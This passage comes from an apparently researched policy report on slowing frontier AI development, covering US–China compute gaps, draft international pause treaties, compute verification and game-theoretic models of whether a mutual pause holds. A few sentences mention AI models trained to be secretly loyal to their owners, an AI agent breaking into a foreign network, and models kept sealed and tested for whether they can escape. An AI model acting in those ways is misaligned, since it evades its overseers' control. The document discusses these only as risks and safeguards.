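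Parrack also doubts that moving as fast as possible saves time. By late September, OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If working more steadily had prevented those failures, it might have added little delay overall. That is plausible for a mild slowdown, but a year-long delay would be far longer than the time lost to these incidents.

Parrack's best argument concerns security. A lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model weights, and he writes that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need the government's help. A company that is six months ahead with poorly protected weights may be in a worse position than one that is three months ahead with secure ones. But the extra time from a slowdown helps only if companies use it to improve security,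 and a slowdown does not force them to.

### The case against

Each country's compute is divided among companies, and the AI Futures Project pointed out in 2025 that the amount a single project has is what matters. Google then had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China could close much of the gap by forcing its companies to pool their chips. With a nine-to-one ratio between the countries, the pooled project would have at most about 10 per cent of the world's compute, roughly as much as OpenAI had in 2025.

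Pooling its companies' compute would make China a serious competitor to any one American company, but not obviously the leader. It would also take chips from those companies' paying customers and require engineers to combine different kinds of hardware in many places. The American government could pool compute in response, though antitrust law and rivalry between companies would make that harder than in China.

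CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China already has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, even though it has much less compute overall. But final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, so Chinese developers could match a single run and still do far fewer experiments. CSIS also expects a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would make even a single run much harder to match.

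Failed export controls are a greater danger. A country that can slow down without being overtaken at a ratio of 12 to 1 may not be able to at 3 to 1. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and others that the United States can safely pace its own development only if China slows down too. Whether or not that is true, a government that loosened controls on chip sales while slowing its own companies would give away the advantage that makes it safe to slow down.

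Development could also move to other countries. Another Carnegie Endowment (2026) study found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. But limited grid capacity, permitting rules and local opposition are making it harder to build there, and Gulf states are courting developers. A cap that covered only data centres in the United States would give companies one more reason to do their research abroad. November's export rule would not stop them, because it exempts American-headquartered companies from the new licences for the five added countries as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

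Legislators could prevent most of this by applying the cap to a company's compute worldwide, but they could not easily stop researchers from leaving for foreign companies. Wang notes that American laboratories attract engineers, including many from China, partly by offering them far more compute. A strict cap on experiments would weaken that attraction.

The United States can probably slow down without being overtaken if it keeps some research going, enforces export controls and protects model weights. It can't safely assume that it would stay ahead if it stopped altogether for a year, because Parrack's compute figures imply a catch-up time of seven months, even without theft.

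### Domestic rules that can raise global risk

A country can make the world less safe by slowing down in the wrong way, even if it stays ahead. Gan simulates several rules for the leader while the follower races at full speed. In this scenario, an unrestricted leader has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on its own. He assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast.

One rule makes the leader slow down whenever monthly risk would otherwise exceed a ceiling. Another, like the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested, lets the leader's researchers use only older models. If we ignore the follower, the first rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 65 per cent and the second to 68 per cent. With the follower included, the first raises the global chance from 80 per cent to 97 per cent and the second raises it to 87 per cent.

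This happens because both rules let the leader move fairly fast at first and hold it back mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most of the danger in the simulation occurs. The follower then has time to reach equally dangerous capabilities with less knowledge of how to control them. Its contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points in an open race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule on older models.

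A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period. If the leader puts 5 per cent of its compute into capability research and 25 per cent into safety, the global risk falls to 41 per cent. But if it cuts capability research further, to 0.85 per cent, it only just stays ahead and the risk rises again, to 67 per cent, almost all of it from the follower.

These results assume that the danger from both countries ends when either reaches the final milestone, for example because the winner can then protect everyone. Gan also reports what happens if both countries continue to the end:

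| Rule for the leader | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models in research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |

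In the right-hand column, neither rule raises the risk above that of an open race. The finding that these rules backfire therefore depends on the leader being able to protect the world by finishing first. Someone who doubts that the leader could do so has little reason to fear that a risk ceiling makes matters worse, but also less reason to expect much from a slowdown that leaves the follower racing. The limit on research compute reduces the risk under both assumptions, which is a point in favour of a cap like the one in SB 27.

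The simulation also gives the follower a fixed plan. A real government might slow down if the leader did, or speed up if it saw a chance to win. Gan models the conditions for a joint pause separately.

### What is known about Chinese intentions

Much of the public evidence comes from American analysts describing Chinese policy. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers are more interested in applying AI throughout the economy than in building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are competing on things other than building the most capable model, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because they lack resources. China's military and security agencies have nevertheless long wanted AI for attack and defence.

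Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a possible Chinese strategy. China would accept that its models will be a year or two behind, use smuggled chips and stolen research to keep the gap from growing, and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States does. A country with this strategy would not expect recursive self-improvement to decide the race, so an American slowdown would not tempt it to rush to the frontier. It would also see little reason to slow its own AI development.

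According to Feith, executives at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. Their statements show that the companies would go faster if they could, but not whether they would slow down if American developers verifiably did.

Beijing's priorities could also change. Anthropic's leaders began calling for a slowdown only after the company's own models had started to do much of its research. Chinese officials may take the danger more seriously once Chinese models do much of the research at Chinese labs. Or they may conclude that they have to build superintelligence first, which is how Futerman fears governments will react if they only half understand it.

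## What an international slowdown agreement must contain

A company or country can pause only until someone outside the pause takes the lead, so longer pauses need more participants. The scale below combines published estimates of leads and catch-up times, but no single study has proposed or tested it.

| Length of a full pause | Least coordination needed | Who would take the lead without it |
|---|---|---|
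| Weeks | One company | Usually nobody |
| Months | All frontier companies in one country | Domestic competitors |
| Up to the catch-up time, about 7 to 12 months | That country and its allies | Companies that work in, or move to, an allied country |
| Years | The United States and China, then every state able to host frontier development | China, then developers elsewhere |

The 7 to 12 months apply if the United States pauses while China is behind. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer.

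The last row relies partly on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up within a couple of years.

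Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how far up this scale a slowdown has to go. Amodei puts global coordination last among his three steps, and Lifland reads his November essay as implying that domestic measures could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland expects safety work to take many years and thinks it will need a deal with China.

### Two detailed proposals

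Scher and colleagues propose halting progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, so they also describe a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI improve slowly under joint supervision. In the project's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced the scenario in July, say superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. They call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The 2029 start date already looks late compared with the group's newer forecasts.

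*Plan A* calls a lasting halt "Plan S", and Lifland cites the draft by Scher and colleagues as an example. As quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, *Plan A* says people should prefer Plan S if they think a deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early in the deal would add little to safety. It also warns that even a well-run Plan S could collapse into another race within a decade or so.

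### Parties

Both proposals start with the United States and China. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two countries form an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body coordinates the restrictions and inspections. The council can admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect nearly every other country to join the agreement eventually.

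Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that other countries would join the plan later as observers with little real say. It argues that their participation isn't strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. That seems too dismissive of Taiwan, since both proposals depend on controlling the chip supply and TSMC makes many of the world's most advanced chips there.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a broader agreement between China and all NATO members. More founding members would give the agreement more legitimacy and leave companies fewer places to move to. But negotiations would take longer, and each member might want a veto over later changes.

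### What the agreement limits

Scher and colleagues limit the number of operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need neither.

This limit would be strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

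The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit makes a large secret training run impractical, but not a small one. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about two weeks to perform 10²².

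Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend that each year, developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would exceed the limit needed. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the operations needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

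For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Plan A begins with a temporary pause on all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Companies keep competing and selling their models, but they must publish their algorithms and give others access to the models. They do not publish the weights, because secret projects could use them to speed up their own research and terrorists could remove the safeguards. In the mid-2030s the two countries hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans, so that AI models can work on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

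A ceiling on capabilities is closer to what the parties care about, and better algorithms don't weaken it. But inspectors can count operations, whereas two governments could easily disagree about whether a model has reached "genius" level. An agreement would probably need both limits, so that the cap on operations restricts training while experts argue about capabilities.

### How inspectors would check compliance

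A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), explains why most proposals begin with compute: it is measurable, and few companies have enough of it. Checks on compute and people fall into four layers:

| Layer | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many advanced chips exist and where most of them are | What the chips are doing, or that none are missing | Governments could start now |
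| Data-centre inspections | That declared chips are present and connected as agreed | Exactly what they compute | Possible now if the host grants access |
| Workload checks | Whether declared chips train models or only run approved ones | Anything about undeclared chips | Still in development |
| Checks on personnel | Whether known researchers and companies appear to comply | That nobody is working in secret | Familiar from other fields, largely untested for AI |

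An agreement must include a count of advanced chips. Only a few factories make them, so inspectors there could record each new chip and track it to its buyer. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity-use data, whistleblower tips and intelligence gathering. The AI Futures Project estimates that such methods could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

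The two groups disagree about how much the remaining 1.5 per cent matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid that share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The hidden share would also shrink as monitored data centres grew, falling to 0.015 per cent if total compute increased 100-fold. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger also depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right if a project needs a fixed amount of compute to build something dangerous, because growth elsewhere would not hinder it. The share matters more if the monitored countries can use their larger compute to defend themselves.

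An agreement could eventually cover ordinary computers too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would consider restricting consumer hardware only if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then cap sales or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody can use them to train AI.

**Data-centre inspections.** Inspectors who know where the chips are can visit them. Plan A moves almost all chips to licensed data centres and lets each country's auditors inspect the other's centres. *Article VII*, a draft treaty article on chip use, compares such inspections to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets countries keep nuclear material if inspectors can confirm it is used peacefully.

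Besides counting chips, inspectors could make it harder to use them for training. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could require slow connections between chips and check the cables. This safeguard would become unreliable if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on such methods.

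**Workload checks.** Inspectors need technical evidence of what chips are computing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which confirms that chips only run permitted models, from training verification, which confirms that training stays within agreed limits. Inference-only verification is enough for a full pause on training, but Amodei's idea of pacing would need the more demanding training verification if China joined, because training would continue. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

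Inspectors can check a data centre by repeating part of its work. The data centre records what goes into and out of its chips, and inspectors re-run a random sample to see whether they get the same results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes adding physical monitoring, accounting for all computing resources, and wiping the chips' memory. It also proposes doing the re-runs on several kinds of trusted hardware, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the check.

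Inspectors can detect cheating by re-running a very small random sample of jobs. If they re-run 0.1 per cent of jobs and 1,000 jobs are fraudulent, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 5,000 fraudulent jobs it is over 99 per cent. A large training run involves so much computation that even sparse sampling should expose it, as long as the records cover everything the chips did. The harder problem is letting a rival's inspectors repeat the work without seeing trade secrets or customers' data. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but doing so for large models still takes a great deal of computation.

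Workload checks are the least ready of the four layers. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be switched back on to serve customers, which would make a treaty much cheaper. In July, Astral Codex Ten expected that the tools Plan A needs would take one or two years.

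Companies' own records are a weaker substitute. Larsen and Dean want companies to log how they use their chips, but concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies had a strong incentive to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be enough for a domestic cap, but a foreign government would also have to trust the auditors.

The post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the rules negotiators consider will depend largely on whether anyone can verify them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties in verifying mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. An agreement that covers large data centres but not the AI in drones would be much easier to reach, and would still cover the work that leads to superintelligence.

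**Checks on personnel.** *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban, many borrowed from other fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for a whistleblower's family, which might matter more than money to a researcher in an authoritarian country.

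Such measures make secrecy riskier, but inspectors who find nothing can't be sure that nothing is hidden. Some are also of limited use. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, but none has ever done so. Scher suggests lie detectors only as an extra source of leads, because scientists have not established that they are reliable.

### Why research is harder to check than training

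A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses a great deal of electricity, but a few people can test a research idea on a small machine. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the capacity that the 2025 draft allows anyone to keep outside monitored facilities. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

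Forbidden research is also hard to define. Inspectors can compare a training run with a numerical limit, but a method that makes a medical model more efficient might also improve a general one. To judge the method, inspectors would have to understand the work and often guess at its purpose. The company would then have to show its best ideas to people who might pass them on.

Bans on large experiments would slow even undetected research, because many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring much larger gains at large scale. The pool of experts is also small. Scher and colleagues think tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this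 speculative.

Automating AI research weakens the argument that inspectors only need to watch a limited number of people. Once AI models do most of the research, a secret project needs few human experts, and anyone can copy the models. But governments can monitor AI models closely without violating anybody's privacy. Inspectors could require declared data centres to run only approved models, and could check the models' output for forbidden research. The falling need for human experts favours an early agreement, while the research still depends on people and before models that can replace them have spread.

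Plan A mostly avoids a secret contest between researchers and inspectors by making research public. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main way the parties would decide what to regulate. Countries would see one another's work and could agree to ban whatever they considered dangerous. A company would find it harder to hide a breakthrough or train a model to be secretly loyal to its owners. But a covert project could also use the published research, and would then need only chips.

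### Responding to violations

If inspectors cannot account for some chips, the discrepancy may be an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. An agreement therefore needs both penalties and a procedure for judging such evidence.

Scher and colleagues propose that members respond to a violation first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and say they could then use other means of disrupting a project if it came close to superintelligence. Members could match the response to the violation, but sanctions usually work slowly, and a country that already has its chips could resume training within days. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that an agreement should destroy the chips, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

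Plan A also lets countries keep their chips, but puts new data centres where a rival could quickly seize them. Under this scheme, called mutually assured compute destruction, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips before its rival could take them. Forethought describes a further safeguard in which American chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, so China could disable them by withholding the messages.

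Destroying compute would be much faster than sanctions, but no government would want to destroy much of the world's supply over a late report or a few hundred missing chips. By the 2030s, hospitals and banks might also depend on that compute, so a false alarm could do enormous damage. An agreement that used this threat would also need milder penalties for small violations, such as a temporary reduction in the violator's compute. Whether either threat would deter a government that wanted to cheat depends on what it could gain before the others responded.

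### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues propose stopping non-members from obtaining chips or chipmaking equipment, and imposing sanctions on any country that tries to build superintelligence anyway. If the United States and China both enforced these controls, non-members would have no other major supplier. The controls would therefore be much stronger than today's American ones, which Chinese companies have partly avoided by renting chips abroad.

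Plan A relies more on incentives. Countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to AI models and a share of the wealth AI creates. The plan still requires the two powers to control the chip supply, because a country might take these benefits and also run a secret project.

Finke assumes that at least one non-member might acquire enough chips to compete, and that members could not reliably prevent this. Members would then need the right to relax their own limits or leave the agreement. That right makes countries more willing to join, but it also lets a fairly small non-member put the whole agreement in doubt.

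### Sharing the benefits

China is behind, so a freeze on current capabilities would keep it in second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept this permanently, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. Plan A would instead offer China equality. Companies in many countries could catch up with the frontier using published algorithms, and the American and Chinese ceilings would rise together.

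Equality would end the United States' lead, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own agreement. In return, their draft mainly offers the continued use of existing AI, access to infrastructure for permitted purposes, and safety from a rival's superintelligence. Plan A promises far more. In its scenario, a yearly payment to each citizen grows from $25,000 in 2033 to the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035, as Astral Codex Ten reports. Such figures are much too speculative to put in a treaty. The parties could instead negotiate access to models and compute, which they could measure and deliver from the first year.

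A government that already fears superintelligence would more readily accept the proposal by Scher and colleagues, while one that mainly fears falling behind would more readily accept Plan A. The AI Futures Project expects the leading American companies to oppose Plan A strongly, because they would lose the most power under it.

### Who decides that it is safe to resume

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate change, and found that none had specific criteria for ending once it had succeeded. Most instead have rules for what happens when a member wants to leave. Having no criteria for ending may work for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody wants back. But most supporters of an AI slowdown want development to resume eventually, so they need a way to decide when.

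The clearest conditions for ending a slowdown are not the most informative. Everyone can tell when a five-year limit has expired, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could assess the danger, but governments might reject its judgment, and companies would have a lot of money at stake in its decision. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion for choosing a condition, followed by respect for national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

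The question put to the experts also matters. They could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. This is the right comparison, but the estimates would be easy to dispute. Or they could judge whether researchers have solved a fixed list of technical problems, as mathematicians do with prize problems. That would be easier to verify, but the list might omit a danger that turns out to be important.

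Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would first run for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe development. Members would then gradually raise the limit on training. This lets governments sign before they agree on what safety means, but it postpones the hardest negotiation to a time when some of them may be eager to leave.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of success and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project would develop AI cautiously. That consensus may be impossible to reach fully during a halt, because researchers could not test their methods on superintelligence. The draft also leaves open who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

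Plan A replaces one large decision with many small ones about whether to raise the ceiling. Researchers can study each new level before moving to the next, so the evidence improves as they go. But much of that evidence would come from AI models that people don't yet trust. Under the plan, people therefore keep those models in sealed data centres, monitor them with models from other companies and countries, and test whether they can escape. People give AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons only when they are very certain it is aligned, perhaps around 2040.

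*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring compute but no real procedure for making decisions. Under Plan A, if a country dislikes someone's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". The objection is serious because the outcome of a disagreement depends on the default. Either country can prolong the slowdown if the ceiling stays where it is until both agree to raise it, whereas either can end the slowdown if the ceiling rises on schedule unless both object. Requiring both to agree before the ceiling rises is safer while the agreement holds, but it gives a frustrated government more reason to leave.

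Governments will want a right to leave the agreement. Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His example is a non-member that has acquired enough chips to reach the training limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so members would have time to respond. A shorter notice period would give the remaining members less warning, while a longer one might tempt a worried government to break the agreement instead. Even with a clear clause, a withdrawal may be disputed, since the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

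### What the United States and China have agreed

So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. They made the decision at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would also give the US government insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

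Chinese and US teams met in September, during trade consultations in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. It also described deep mistrust, partly over American accusations that China steals AI technology.

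When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, although the United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials were discussing guardrails while President Trump rejected them in public.

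In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements after the talks.

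These arrangements involve the right two countries, but they don't limit training or research, and they give neither side inspection rights. An incident channel could help prevent a crisis if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network. It would do little to detect a breach of an agreement, because a cheating government would not report it. The two governments also haven't announced any joint policy towards other countries that might build frontier AI, or any plan to share its benefits.

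The dialogue does fit the first stage of the gradual approach that Scher and colleagues describe. Officials could use it to agree on how to count chips, or to test verification tools in a few data centres, without first agreeing to slow down. Astral Codex Ten expected the tools to take one or two years from July 2026, which would make them ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research before the end of 2027. An agreement reached before the tools are ready would have to rely on cruder methods, and might have to begin by switching off many of the data centres it is meant to monitor.

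## When two rivals would keep to a pause

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would still have to decide, month after month, whether to comply or to resume in secret. Gan models this decision as a game between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. In the game, a pause means both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research.

A mutual pause can reduce risk more than a pause by the leader alone because it can last longer than the follower would need to catch up. In Gan's simulations, if both countries stop for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in an open race to 7 per cent, assuming the first country to finish can then protect the world. If the danger instead lasts until both have finished, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 99 to 79 per cent.

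### The four outcomes

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control. Each gets half the control if both pause or both advance. If only one advances, it gets all the control and the other gets none. A catastrophe destroys everything, and Gan assumes its probability is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

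| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the choice between pausing and advancing is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that advances gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused.

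Monitoring makes a breakout less attractive because, if inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the open race. The threat to restart is credible because that country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make while a secret programme was running. The response window, w, is the number of months in which the other country can still respond effectively. If findings come at random, a secret programme escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). A country has no reason to cheat as long as

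3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

There is also a maximum for m, because both countries have to consent. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a country can get 1.0 by refusing the agreement and racing. It therefore accepts only if 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, well below this limit.

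A shorter window raises the minimum but not the maximum. The two are equal when w = 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With any shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by pausing.

### Why the window shrinks

If the follower breaks out, the window is the time it needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The restart time is zero in the main example. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later has more of them.

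Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. After two years, the follower would have 16 times as much compute, and its own research would start at four times the speed. Its catch-up time would fall by only about half, because extra compute doesn't help it learn from the leader any faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
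|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At 18 months, each country's payoff from pausing is only slightly higher than the 1.0 it gets from racing. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The capability gap between them hasn't changed, so a government that watched only that gap would get no warning.

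A fixed inspection standard can fail for the same reason. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but after a year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

### What makes an agreement last longer

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep pausing |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
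| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, so a window of 3.45 months is enough. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the follower could no longer catch up before the pause ends. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 months even on the first day.

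Equal safety research makes pausing safer. Gan's simulations suggest that it reduces the risk during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. In the game, that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. The countries are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

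The time needed to restart affects how negotiators should write a withdrawal clause. If the four months' notice that Finke recommends also applied after a breach, the agreement in Gan's example would last only until about month four. A treaty should therefore let members respond to a confirmed breach immediately, whatever notice it requires for an ordinary withdrawal.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

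An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower relies less on diffusion from the leader. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. Parrack's estimate of the compute gap implies a catch-up time of about seven months, so a pause between the United States and China could become unsustainable soon after it began.

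If a follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement would then be possible at the original cost of monitoring, but one could start if monitoring cost half as much.

If the countries also have equally capable models, either can take the lead on the first day of a breakout. How long an agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead has to be before the other country can no longer respond. In Gan's example, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is enough, but if it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

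How long the agreement lasts also depends on how the countries expect to divide the gains. If the leader expects 60 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the follower has less reason to cooperate and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. If the leader expects 45 per cent, it lasts until month 25.7. Plan A gives China a larger share of the benefits, which could strengthen an agreement, but it also helps China catch up technically, which could weaken it.

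*The IAEA Solution* models another kind of bargain, in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. There too, when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the countries can avoid a race depends on the gap between them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative too. The results change greatly if the game uses the risks from Gan's own simulations, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement still lasts only until month 10.4.

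A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a pause last longer. If development at full speed has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts 0.1 months. The figure of 18.9 months in the main example is therefore not a forecast. The finding that growing compute shortens the time to respond is more reliable.

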